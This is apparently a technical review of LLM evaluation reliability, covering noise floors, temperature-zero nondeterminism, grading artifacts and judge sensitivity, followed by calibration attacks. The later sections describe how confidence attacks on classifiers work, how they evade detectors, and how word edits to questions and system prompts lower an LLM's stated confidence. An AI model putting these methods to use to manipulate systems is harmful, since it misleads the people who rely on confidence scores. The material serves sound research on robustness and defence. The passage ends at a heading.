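If a model's chance of success rises by 0.4 on half the questions and falls by 0.4 on the other half, its accuracy does not change, but its instability and worst-tail degradation are both 0.4.

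Both measures are positive even when the added text has no effect. If every question had a 0.5 chance of success in both conditions, 20 trials of each would still produce an average absolute change of about 13 points. The worst tenth of questions would show an average drop of about 28 points, because sorting the questions by their measured change puts the unluckiest ones together. Zhang and colleagues estimated these noise floors with a bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from the data already collected:

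1. For each question, take the 20 replies the model gave without added text.
2. Draw 20 replies from them at random, allowing repeats, to stand in for the baseline.
3. Draw ten groups of two from the same replies to stand in for the ten texts.
4. Calculate both measures from these draws, repeat the process 1,000 times and average the results.

All the draws come from replies without added text, so any difference between the groups is due to chance. Zhang and colleagues subtracted this average from the observed score. The table gives some of their results, in percentage points, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

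| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability: observed, floor, adjusted | Worst tail: observed, floor, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 9.5, 4.6, 4.9 | 28.9, 16.8, 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 9.8, 3.6, 6.2 | 36.6, 14.9, 21.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 6.6, 5.3, 1.2 | 26.6, 18.1, 8.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.0 | 13.9, 2.6, 11.3 | 65.3, 12.1, 53.2 |

On all four benchmarks, GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points, its adjusted instability was at most 4.9, and its adjusted drop on the worst tenth of questions was at most 12.2. Mistral-Large-3 lost only 3.0 points of accuracy on GPQA, but its adjusted drop on the worst tenth of questions was 53.2 points. Noise accounts for about half of GPT-5.5's observed instability on GPQA and four-fifths of gpt-oss-120b's.

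Subtracting the floor probably removes too much. The bootstrap assumes that the text affects no question, so the worst tenth is entirely due to bad luck. If the added text does make some questions harder for the model, those questions fill part of the worst tenth, and luck contributes less. Zhang and colleagues also used half of the trials to find the worst questions and the other half to measure the drop on them, which avoids this problem. The resulting estimates were higher than the adjusted ones in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. On GPQA, they were 15.6 for GPT-5.5 and 61.7 for Mistral-Large-3.

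Dividing the trials in half also shows whether the same questions are affected each time. If the changes were random, those in one half would be unrelated to those in the other. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlation between halves ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 across models, so much of the effect was real. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the correlation was only 0.22, which fits its small adjusted instability. Different models were affected on different questions, and the average correlation between models on MMLU-Pro was 0.00. An evaluator therefore can't use one model's results to predict which questions will be unstable for another.

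Noise can also create a false explanation for instability. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the text had more effect on questions where the model was already uncertain. They first found a correlation of 0.66, but they had measured both the uncertainty and the change from the same baseline trials, so an unlucky set of trials could raise both numbers. When they used separate trials for each, the correlation fell to 0.21.

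The results apply best to models that answer without much reasoning. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its adjusted worst-tail drop on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4. Adding irrelevant text also differs from rewording a question, so these numbers do not predict how often a paraphrase will change an answer.

The method works for paraphrases if the evaluator replaces the ten texts with ten wordings. However, $\Delta_i$ averages over all ten before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects can cancel out. If five wordings raise the chance of success by 0.4 and five lower it by 0.4, $\Delta_i$ is zero. To detect these effects, an evaluator has to measure each wording separately, and two trials of each are too few.

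### Why temperature zero is not enough

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable token, and so give the same reply to the same prompt, but commercial systems sometimes give different replies.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models choose the better of two replies, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature zero. On average, 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the most common verdict on the same comparison. For one of the 29 comparisons, this share reached 50%. Bellibatlu and colleagues set the temperature to zero for all 25 of their models except Claude Opus 4.7, which does not accept a temperature setting. Agreement across repeats still ranged from 63% to 100% across models and tasks.

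Yagubyan suggests that the remaining variation comes from how providers process requests. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on which other requests a server handles at the same time. If two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then change.

Even if a model's output is perfectly repeatable, testing at temperature zero can make a small difference between wordings look like a complete reversal. Suppose the model gives NBC a probability of 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another, and the only other answer is ABC. At temperature zero, it always answers NBC to the first wording and ABC to the second. At temperature one, it answers NBC 51% of the time to the first and 49% to the second. An evaluator should run the test, and repeat the original wording, at whatever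 setting the model's users have, including temperature zero if they run it that way.

### Resampling questions for confidence intervals

A confidence interval for a consistency score should reflect how much the score would change with a different set of questions. Answers to paraphrases of one question are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of answers to different questions. If $N$ questions have $m$ wordings each, average accuracy is $a$, and the results within a wording set have correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the average accuracy is

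$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{Nm}\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

With 100 questions in ten wordings each, an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.8 between answers to the same question, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about ±8.1 points. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report ±2.8. Using 100 wordings per question would narrow the correct interval only to ±8.0, so adding questions helps far more than adding paraphrases.

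A bootstrap can give the interval without an estimate of $\rho$. The evaluator draws a random sample of questions, allowing repeats, and keeps every wording and every run of each question drawn. They repeat this many times, recalculating the score for each sample, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Zhang and colleagues used this method with 1,000 draws. Drawing individual paraphrases instead would distort scores such as strict accuracy, because some of a question's wordings would appear twice and others not at all.

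Questions can also be related to each other. Bellibatlu and colleagues' 250 relevance questions come from only 50 search topics, so resampling topics is safer than resampling individual questions. They recalculated their overall results this way, and no conclusion changed.

### Replies in the wrong format

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury tested whether rewording affects a reply's format separately from its answer. They gave eight small open models 4,000 news items to sort into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with the category and some supporting phrases from the item. Maiti and Chowdhury worded the instructions four ways and ran each version three times.

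With the original instructions, 98.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies contained valid JSON, but with one paraphrase only 31.2% did. Yet when the researchers looked for the category in the text itself, it matched the one the model had given under the original instructions 94.1% of the time. One broken reply had the correct category but listed the supporting phrases without the brackets that JSON requires. A program that marked every unreadable reply wrong would have recorded a large drop in accuracy, although most of the answers had not changed.

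Repeated runs rule out chance as the main cause. With the original instructions, Qwen2.5-7B produced valid JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of items and the same category in all three for 97.7%. Rewording therefore had a small effect on the category and a very large one on the format. The researchers limited replies to 150 tokens, which may have caused some of the format failures by cutting off longer replies before the closing bracket. The models tested have only seven or eight billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

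An evaluator should report the share of replies that can't be parsed as a separate result instead of dropping them or counting them as changed answers. A missing bracket matters in itself if another program needs valid JSON, but a person reading the reply may not care about it.

### The 76-point format swing

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) reported the earlier figure of up to 76 percentage points for the effect of formatting on accuracy. Both Zhang and colleagues and Bellibatlu and colleagues cite it as evidence that models are sensitive to the form of a prompt. The figure is a maximum, so it does not describe a typical change.

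Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions and the labels on the answer options, but not the question.

One of the benchmarks was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A common way to score it is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and take the most probable as its answer, without generating a written reply. The result may not match what the model would write. For example, one template asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option", so the model is unlikely to start with a bare letter.

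When Hua and colleagues scored Google's Gemma-2 9B by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when they let the model write replies and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, check them against the correct answers.

Model rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. For the same four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. With only four models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means most pairs of templates gave the same order.

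The improvement was smaller on GPQA, where the correlation for those four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues report 0.90 for GPQA, but that figure includes three commercial models. Clear gaps between stronger and weaker models would raise the correlation even if the ranking of the weaker models stayed unstable.

A good grading program can work as well as a model judge. On the MATH benchmark, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies algebraic expressions before comparing them, so it recognises different forms of the same answer. The rank correlation was 0.96 with either the program or the model judge.

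The ARC-Challenge comparison changed the grader and also switched the material being graded from option probabilities to written replies, so it doesn't show how often a grader misread a given reply. Hua and colleagues also did not rerun the experiment behind the 76-point figure, so we don't know how much of that swing came from scoring.

### Whether model judges are any more reliable

Replacing a rigid grading program with a model judge may only swap one source of grading error for another if the judge is also sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items, varying the wording of the instruction. One version was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another used the word "accurate" instead. The table shows the average drop in agreement from rewording, after subtracting the variation between repeats.

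| Task | Loss of agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choose the reply that people preferred | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 3.4 |

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. After they allowed for the possibility that models from one company share weaknesses, only the losses on coherence and factual truth were clearly above 2 points, the smallest loss they considered important. None of the judges came from OpenAI, and nobody independently checked that the pairs of instructions required the same judgement.

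Yagubyan tested two OpenAI judges with two equivalent prompts, running each prompt 20 times on ten comparisons. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and comparison. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because a judge that is split almost evenly can produce different majorities in two sets of 20 runs. Yagubyan also chose pairs of replies of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which makes a stable preference less likely.

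Hua and colleagues gave their judge a correct answer to compare with each reply, which neither of the other two studies did. Grading is usually easier this way. They measured how well the judge's grades agreed with human grades using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. Agreement was almost perfect on the multiple-choice benchmarks (0.98 to 1.00), and lower on MATH (0.86) and NarrativeQA (0.67), which asks open-ended questions about stories. On ARC-Challenge, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the results.

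An evaluator can also keep the judge's instructions the same for every reply, so that their wording cannot cause a difference in grades between two paraphrases of a question. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) treat a fully reworded judging prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests. They check each prompt for stability under smaller changes, such as typing errors, line breaks and synonyms.

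Fixed instructions don't prevent random grading errors, which can add up across a wording set. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of marking each correct reply wrong, a model that answers every question correctly in all ten wordings would have a measured strict accuracy of only about 82%. The evaluator can reduce this problem by grouping replies that give the same answer to a question and grading each group once.

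### What survives the dispute

Good grading removes much of the variation in overall accuracy, but individual results still change. Hua and colleagues had three students grade the replies to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. Across the six benchmarks, 73% of questions had the same result under every template, but on GPQA only 52% did. The other 27% overall had both right and wrong replies, which fits the earlier finding that gains and losses can cancel in an accuracy score. Hua and colleagues take the high overall agreement as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. Without repeated runs of each template, we can't tell how many questions would have had mixed results even if the wording had stayed the same.

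*JudgeSense* fills part of that gap, because a judge deciding whether a statement is true is also a language model answering a question. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared each rewording with repeats of the same instruction, and agreement fell on all four tasks. Misread replies are unlikely to explain the drop, because the judges had only a few permitted answers. The results are therefore good evidence that wording has an effect beyond random variation, provided that the instructions in each pair really were equivalent.

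For strong models, the effect of wording may be not much larger than random variation. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate of 3.1% on GSM8K is about as large as the variation that Yagubyan found at temperature zero, although that was on a different task with different models. An evaluator would need to run the original GSM8K questions repeatedly to tell how much of the 3.1% came from wording. Wording could have a much larger effect on the weaker models with mismatch rates above 20%.

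## Attacks that change a classifier's confidence but not its answer

A calibration attack is an adversarial perturbation that changes a model's confidence but not its answer. For example, a model that answered "NBC" with 0.9 confidence might still answer "NBC" after the attack, but with 0.5 confidence. A paraphrase can change both. The method comes from work on image classifiers published between 2021 and 2024. Image classifiers suit it because they output a probability for every category and an attacker can change pixels by arbitrarily small amounts.

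### The first attack

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced an attack called ACE, short for Attack on Confidence Estimation. It lowers a classifier's confidence in its right answers and raises it in its wrong ones. For each image, the attack works as follows:

1. Calculate, for each pixel value, whether increasing it would raise or lower the confidence in the classifier's answer.
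2. Change every pixel value by a small amount $\epsilon$, in the direction that lowers confidence if the answer is right and raises it if the answer is wrong.
3. Run the classifier on the changed image, and stop if it still gives the same answer.
4. If the answer has changed, halve $\epsilon$ and try again, up to a limit of 15 attempts. If every attempt fails, keep the original image.

ACE leaves accuracy unchanged because it never uses an image that would get a different answer. It also needs smaller changes to the image than an ordinary adversarial attack, which fails unless it changes the classifier's answer. ACE does some damage as soon as one wrong answer has higher confidence than one right answer.

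Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a company that lends money to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the company could raise the model's confidence in applicants who will default. The company would not catch this attack by monitoring the model's accuracy, because the accuracy would not change.

They tested ACE on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The table gives their results for EfficientNetB0, a classifier that was right on 77.67% of the photographs both with and without the attack. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the error rate among accepted answers when a user accepts only the most confident ones, averaged over every possible cut-off.

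| Largest change to a pixel value | Brier score | Average error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 6.9% |
| 0.00005 | 0.343 | 8.1% |
| 0.0005 | 0.516 | 29.2% |
| 0.005 | 0.815 | 55.3% |

This Brier score adds up the squared errors for all categories and can reach 2, so it isn't comparable with the Brier scores given earlier for single answers.

The last row is close to the worst possible result. Suppose a share $e$ of the answers is wrong and every wrong answer has higher confidence than every right one. The error rate is then 100% until the user has accepted a share $e$ of all answers, and $e/c$ once the share accepted is some larger $c$. The average over all cut-offs is

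$$e+\int_e^1\frac{e}{c}\,dc = e\,\bigl(1+\ln(1/e)\bigr)$$

which is 55.8% when $e$ is 22.33%. The attack therefore reversed the classifier's ranking almost completely. A user who accepted only the most confident fifth of its answers would have found nearly all of them wrong.

These results come from a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the classifier. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send images to the classifier and see its output. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box version calculates the pixel changes using ten other networks and queries the target only for its answers. With changes of up to 0.05, this attack raised EfficientNetB0's average error rate among accepted answers to 30.1%.

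The smallest white-box changes may be hard to use in practice. Ordinary image files store each colour value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the image would round away a change of 0.0005. An attacker would have to feed unrounded numbers directly to the classifier to use changes that small. The black-box changes are several steps in size and would mostly survive rounding.

ACE also requires the true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attacker could use another accurate model's predictions instead. In the loan example, the attacker could simply raise confidence in every approval and lower it in every rejection.

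### Four attacks with one constraint

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, turned the idea into four attacks. Let $k$ be the classifier's answer to the original image, $\tilde{x}$ the changed image and $p_j(\tilde{x})$ the probability that the classifier gives to category $j$. The underconfidence attack minimises the lead of the chosen category over the runner-up:

$$p_k(\tilde{x})-\max_{j\neq k}p_j(\tilde{x})$$

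The overconfidence attack minimises $1-p_k(\tilde{x})$. The overconfidence and underconfidence attacks must both keep $k$ as the classifier's answer and keep the change to each pixel value within a set limit. The maximum miscalibration attack uses the underconfidence attack on correct answers and the overconfidence attack on wrong ones, as ACE does. The random confidence attack moves the confidence for each image towards a random target, so the resulting confidences look less suspicious than a cluster of extreme values.

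The main experiments used a black-box search that changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if the objective improves and the answer stays the same. This search needs the classifier's probabilities, whereas the black-box version of ACE needs only the answers. Obadinma and colleagues attacked 500 test images from each dataset, allowing up to 1,000 steps per image and a change of up to 0.05 per pixel value. The table gives the ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for two classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

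| Attack | ResNet-50: ECE | ResNet-50: average confidence | Vision Transformer: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | 0.064 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 0.572 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 0.043 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 0.616 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.549 |

ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.881 and the Vision Transformer's was 0.935, with or without an attack.

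ResNet-50's reported ECE under the random confidence attack is 0.558. It would be about 0.39 if the model's confidences were spread evenly between 0.01 and 1, regardless of whether its answers were right. The difference suggests that the attack's search often goes well past its random target.

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For images that ResNet-50 initially classified with nearly 90% confidence, lowering confidence by ten percentage points took an average of 8.5 queries, and trying to raise it by the same amount took 36.5. For the Vision Transformer, the averages were 20 and 884.

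The white-box version was less effective on ResNet-50, even though it had more information. With maximum miscalibration, it raised the ECE to only 0.187. Obadinma and colleagues think this is because the changes that affect confidence most would also change the answer, so the constraint rules them out. A low ECE after a white-box attack is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

### The highest possible ECE

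The fixed answer limits how high an attack can push the ECE. Suppose a classifier has $K$ categories and accuracy $q$. The gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin can't exceed the average gap between confidence and outcome for the answers in it, so

$$\text{ECE}\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|c_i-y_i|$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is its outcome, 1 or 0. A wrong answer contributes most at confidence 1, where its gap is 1. A right answer contributes most at the lowest confidence it can have without losing its place as the answer. The probabilities add up to 1, so the highest of them is at least $1/K$, and the gap for a right answer is at most $1-1/K$. The maximum is therefore

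$$(1-q)\cdot 1+q\left(1-\frac1K\right)=1-\frac{q}{K}$$

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, this ceiling is $1-0.881/100$, or 0.991. With two categories and the same accuracy, it would be 0.56. The ceiling is 1 for any confidence measure that can be 0 for the chosen answer, such as stated confidence.

Maximum miscalibration raised ResNet-50's ECE from 0.052 to 0.606, well short of 0.991. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of steps, but the objective probably matters more. The attack lowers confidence by shrinking the answer's lead over the runner-up, which reaches zero as soon as the two tie, and this can happen while the answer's confidence is still nearly 0.5. The search stops when the lead falls below 0.01, and the median number of queries was only about 42. If the wrong answers were all at confidence 1, the average confidence of 0.502 would mean the right answers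 averaged about 0.43, and the ECE would be about 0.62, close to the measured value. An objective that minimised $p_k$ itself might raise the ECE further.

### Why overconfidence barely changes the ECE

If an attack raises every confidence to 1, the ECE equals the error rate, $1-q$, where $q$ is the accuracy. For ResNet-50 that is 0.119, close to the measured 0.124. The attack raised the average confidence to 0.996, nearly the maximum, but a classifier that is right 88% of the time can be only 12 points overconfident on average. The same attack on a classifier with 40% accuracy could produce an ECE of 0.6.

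On the Vision Transformer, the overconfidence attack improved the ECE from 0.064 to 0.043. The classifier had been underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.882 and an accuracy of 0.935, so raising its confidence brought the two closer together. But the attack also raises confidence in wrong answers, so a confidence cut-off would send fewer of them to a human reviewer, and an evaluator who checked only the ECE would miss this harm.

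### Detecting the attacks

Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors that other researchers had built to tell attacked images from clean ones. The table gives each detector's AUROC on CIFAR-100. The AUROC here is the chance that the detector ranks an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one. For comparison, the table also includes ordinary attacks, which try to change the answer. All the attacks used the same black-box search.

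| Detector | Ordinary attack | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Intrinsic Dimensionality | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.545 |
| Mahalanobis Distance | 0.998 | 0.781 | 0.894 |
| SpectralDefense | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.716 |

All three detectors did worse on calibration attacks, and two did little better than chance on at least one such attack. But Mahalanobis Distance still separated most of the attacked images from the clean ones, and all three detectors scored between 0.870 and 0.990 on white-box maximum miscalibration attacks on photographs of traffic signs.

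### Defences and their cost

The next table shows how several defences for ResNet-50 performed against maximum miscalibration on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE on clean images | ECE after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Calibration attack adversarial training | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
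| AAA | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that uses one factor to soften or sharpen all of a classifier's probabilities, lowered the ECE on clean images but did not protect against the attacks.

Adversarial training teaches a classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. The ordinary version uses attacks that try to change the answer, and it lowered accuracy by nine points. Obadinma and colleagues proposed a version that trains on underconfidence and overconfidence attacks instead, which lowered accuracy by only four points. The ECE was still 0.504, possibly because the training examples came from the weaker white-box attack. Galil and El-Yaniv also found that adversarial training gave no significant protection, although their results depend on the size of the change to the image. With a change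 of 0.0005, the average error rate among accepted answers was 14.5% with adversarial training and 29.2% without it. With a change of 0.005, it was slightly higher with the training (57.0% against 55.3%).

Stronger adversarial training does more harm to accuracy and calibration on clean images. Obadinma and colleagues tested a different network that ranked first on RobustBench, a leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers. Its ECE after the attack was 0.248, but on clean images it was only 69.0% accurate and had an ECE of 0.137.

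AAA slightly alters the classifier's output to mislead attackers who search by trial and error. It worked well on ResNet-50, but on the Vision Transformer it raised the ECE on clean images from 0.064 to 0.106. Because it targets attackers who rely on the reported probabilities, it is unlikely to stop those who calculate perturbations on other networks.

Compression scaling, the other defence Obadinma and colleagues proposed, worked best overall. It squeezes the whole range of confidence into the top three or four of 15 bins, so no answer has a confidence below about 0.73. This limits the damage from underconfidence and does almost no harm on clean images. However, its low ECE depends on the classifier being accurate. It would make a classifier that was right half the time severely overconfident. It also leaves the answers in roughly the same order of confidence, so if an attack has given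 wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, a reviewer who checks the least confident answers will still miss the errors.

### Certified calibration

A defence that survives known attacks may fail against a better one, so Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, tried to calculate how bad calibration could get under any attack of a given size. They first showed why adversarial training was not enough. A ResNet-50 with standard training had an ECE of 3.70% on ImageNet, and an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 raised it to 47.23% without changing any answers. The ECE of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 rose much less, from 9.03% to 13.54%, but it was higher than the standard network's before any attack. Raising the adversarially trained network's confidence instead lowered its ECE to 0.91%,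 so it must have been underconfident before the attack.

Certified calibration starts from a smoothed classifier. Emde and colleagues added random noise to 100,000 copies of each image, and took the most common answer and the average confidence. A small change to the image hardly affects the overall collection of noisy copies, so it can't have much effect on either result. Earlier work had turned this into two guarantees for every change of length at most $R$, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The answer stays the same, and if the original confidence is $z$, the new confidence stays between

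$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(z)-R/\sigma\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(z)+R/\sigma\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $R=0.25$, a confidence of 0.90 stays between about 0.78 and 0.96. The guarantees have a small chance of being wrong, because the classifier's behaviour under noise is estimated from samples.

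The worst possible Brier score follows directly. If $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lower and upper limits for answer $i$, every right answer takes its lower limit and every wrong answer its upper limit:

$$\frac1N\Bigl(\sum_{i\ \text{right}}(1-l_i)^2+\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}u_i^2\Bigr)$$

The worst ECE is harder to find because errors within a bin can cancel, and changing a confidence can move an answer to another bin. Emde and colleagues searched for the combination of confidences and bins that gives the highest ECE. Their method is approximate, so the true worst case may be higher than the value it gives.

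The Brier score does put a firm limit on the ECE. The ECE can't exceed the average gap between confidence and outcome, and that gap can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. The table applies this limit to Emde and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It uses the best classifiers they trained on attacks that raise the ECE. Certified accuracy is the share of images on which the classifier is right and no change within the radius can alter its answer.

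| Radius $R$ | Certified accuracy | Highest ECE found | Limit from the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Training on these attacks helped most at the larger radii. At radius 1, the highest ECE found was 0.47, compared with 0.56 after ordinary adversarial training. On ImageNet, the gains were only 1% to 2%.

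The guarantees are useful only for very small changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a radius of 0.5 allows a change of about 0.009 in each, or just over two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An ECE of 0.42 is already severe miscalibration. Obadinma and colleagues' attacks changed larger images by up to 0.05 per colour value, which can add up to a length of about 19, so even a guarantee at radius 1 would not cover them.

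### Why the guarantees do not extend to paraphrases

A certificate covers every input within a given distance of the original. For images, the difference in pixel values is a reasonable measure of distance, because a photograph with slightly different brightness still shows the same object. Paraphrases have no agreed distance measure. Changing 24 = 2p to 24 = 3p alters far less text than a full paraphrase, but only the paraphrase leaves the correct answer unchanged. Any limit on changed characters or words that allows the paraphrase would also allow the new equation.

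Embedding distance can be as small for opposites as for synonyms, so a certificate based on it could be mathematically correct and still cover questions with different answers, while leaving out valid paraphrases that lie further away. Smoothing is also difficult to apply to text, because adding a little random noise to an image gives another image, but the words in "Which network first broadcast *Seinfeld*?" can't be changed by a similarly tiny amount.

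Certified calibration also requires the answer to stay the same under every permitted change, but ordinary paraphrases often change a language model's answer. An evaluator can still test every paraphrase on a list of fifty checked ones. This finds the worst result on the list but doesn't limit how bad the result could be for other paraphrases.

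## Changing a language model's stated confidence by altering the prompt

An image classifier answers with its most probable category, and its confidence is that category's probability, so the answer and the confidence depend on each other. A language model that replies "NBC, 90%" writes both as text, so either can change without the other.

Stated confidence is easy to attack because anyone who can send the model a question can see it. But models favour a few round numbers, so most small edits to a question don't change the stated figure, and the attacker learns little about what to try next.

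Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, adapted their earlier work with Guo on calibration attacks to stated confidence. Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. They took 200 questions from each of three benchmarks: TruthfulQA, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning).

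### The attacks and their average effect

The synonym attack deletes each word of the question in turn to measure its effect on the stated confidence, then tries synonyms for the words with the largest effect. The word-edit attack randomly replaces each word with a synonym, swaps it with a neighbouring word or deletes it. A third attack makes random typing errors. All three attacks keep an edit only if it lowers the confidence and the new question still resembles the old one, and they stop if the answer changes.

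The table gives averages over the benchmarks and over four ways of asking for confidence. Drops are in percentage points. The last two rows come from a smaller set of tests on larger models.

| Attack and model | Questions with lower confidence | Average drop on those questions | Average drop on all questions | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 29.3% | 18.5 | 5.8 | 22.2% |
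| Word edits, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 42.5% | 17.6 | 7.6 | 42.0% |
| Word edits, Llama-3-70B | 32.5% | 13.2 | 4.7 | 26.6% |
| Word edits, GPT-4o | 46.7% | 11.9 | 6.6 | 25.0% |

A drop in stated confidence from 90% to about 70% could send an answer to a human reviewer, but for most questions the confidence did not fall. In the two main models, substituting synonyms changed 31% of right answers for Llama-3-8B and 13% for GPT-3.5.

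A calibration attack must leave the answer unchanged, but these attacks can change it. Obadinma and Zhu therefore reran the word-edit attack, rejecting every edit that changed the answer. Stated confidence still fell almost as much, by an average of 9.2 points for Llama-3-8B (about 10.2 without the restriction) and 5.0 points for GPT-3.5 (about 5.1 without it).

Word edits to the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every user's question, lowered confidence by an average of 11.2 points, compared with about 4.8 for edits to the question under the same two ways of asking. An altered system prompt also affects every later user. But the system prompt explains the confidence scale, so some of those edits may have changed what the model was supposed to report.

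### Four ways of asking

Obadinma and Zhu asked for confidence in four ways: directly, after written reasoning, for each step of the reasoning, and in three separate replies. They took the geometric mean of the confidences for the steps. For the three replies, they averaged the confidences and used the most common answer. The table shows how the synonym attack affected each method, averaged over the two main models and the three benchmarks.

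| Way of asking | Confidence before the attack | Questions with lower confidence | Average drop on all questions | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 84% | 9.8% | 3.5 | 10.4% |
| After reasoning | 92% | 12.4% | 2.0 | 11.9% |
| For each step | 70% | 52.6% | 11.7 | 27.9% |
| Average of three replies | 91% | 42.5% | 5.9 | 38.5% |

Asking the model for its confidence at each step produced the least extreme scores, and these were also the easiest to lower. This may be partly because the final score combines the scores from each step, so a drop in any of them lowers it.

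The last row is hard to interpret because the three replies involve random sampling. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of changing its answer each time someone repeats the same question. A search that makes ten attempts and stops at the first change will succeed 40% of the time, even if its edits do nothing. Confidence has the same problem, since a search that keeps any decrease will also keep those that happen by chance. The paper doesn't report how often these searches would succeed if their edits had no effect, so we can't tell how much of the 38.5% is due to the attack and how much to chance.

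A control experiment suggests that much of the change in stated confidence has no consistent direction. When Obadinma and Zhu added 20 random words related to confidence to the system prompt, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence changed on 58% of questions, but its average fell by only 0.3 points. The share of questions affected is therefore a poor measure of harm unless the size of the drop is also reported.

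Grading errors may also have inflated the number of changed answers. If the program could not find an answer in a reply, it recorded "none of the above", which counts as a change because it differs from every real option. The paper describes such replies as rare, but its percentages imply that Llama-3-8B, when it reasoned first, got only 7 of 200 TruthfulQA questions right before the attack. Random guessing would get about 50, and the same model got about 126 when asked directly. The most likely explanation is that the program misread many replies. The typing-error attack changed all seven right answers, which is one of the results behind the paper's headline figure of "up to 100%".

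### Lower confidence can mean better calibration

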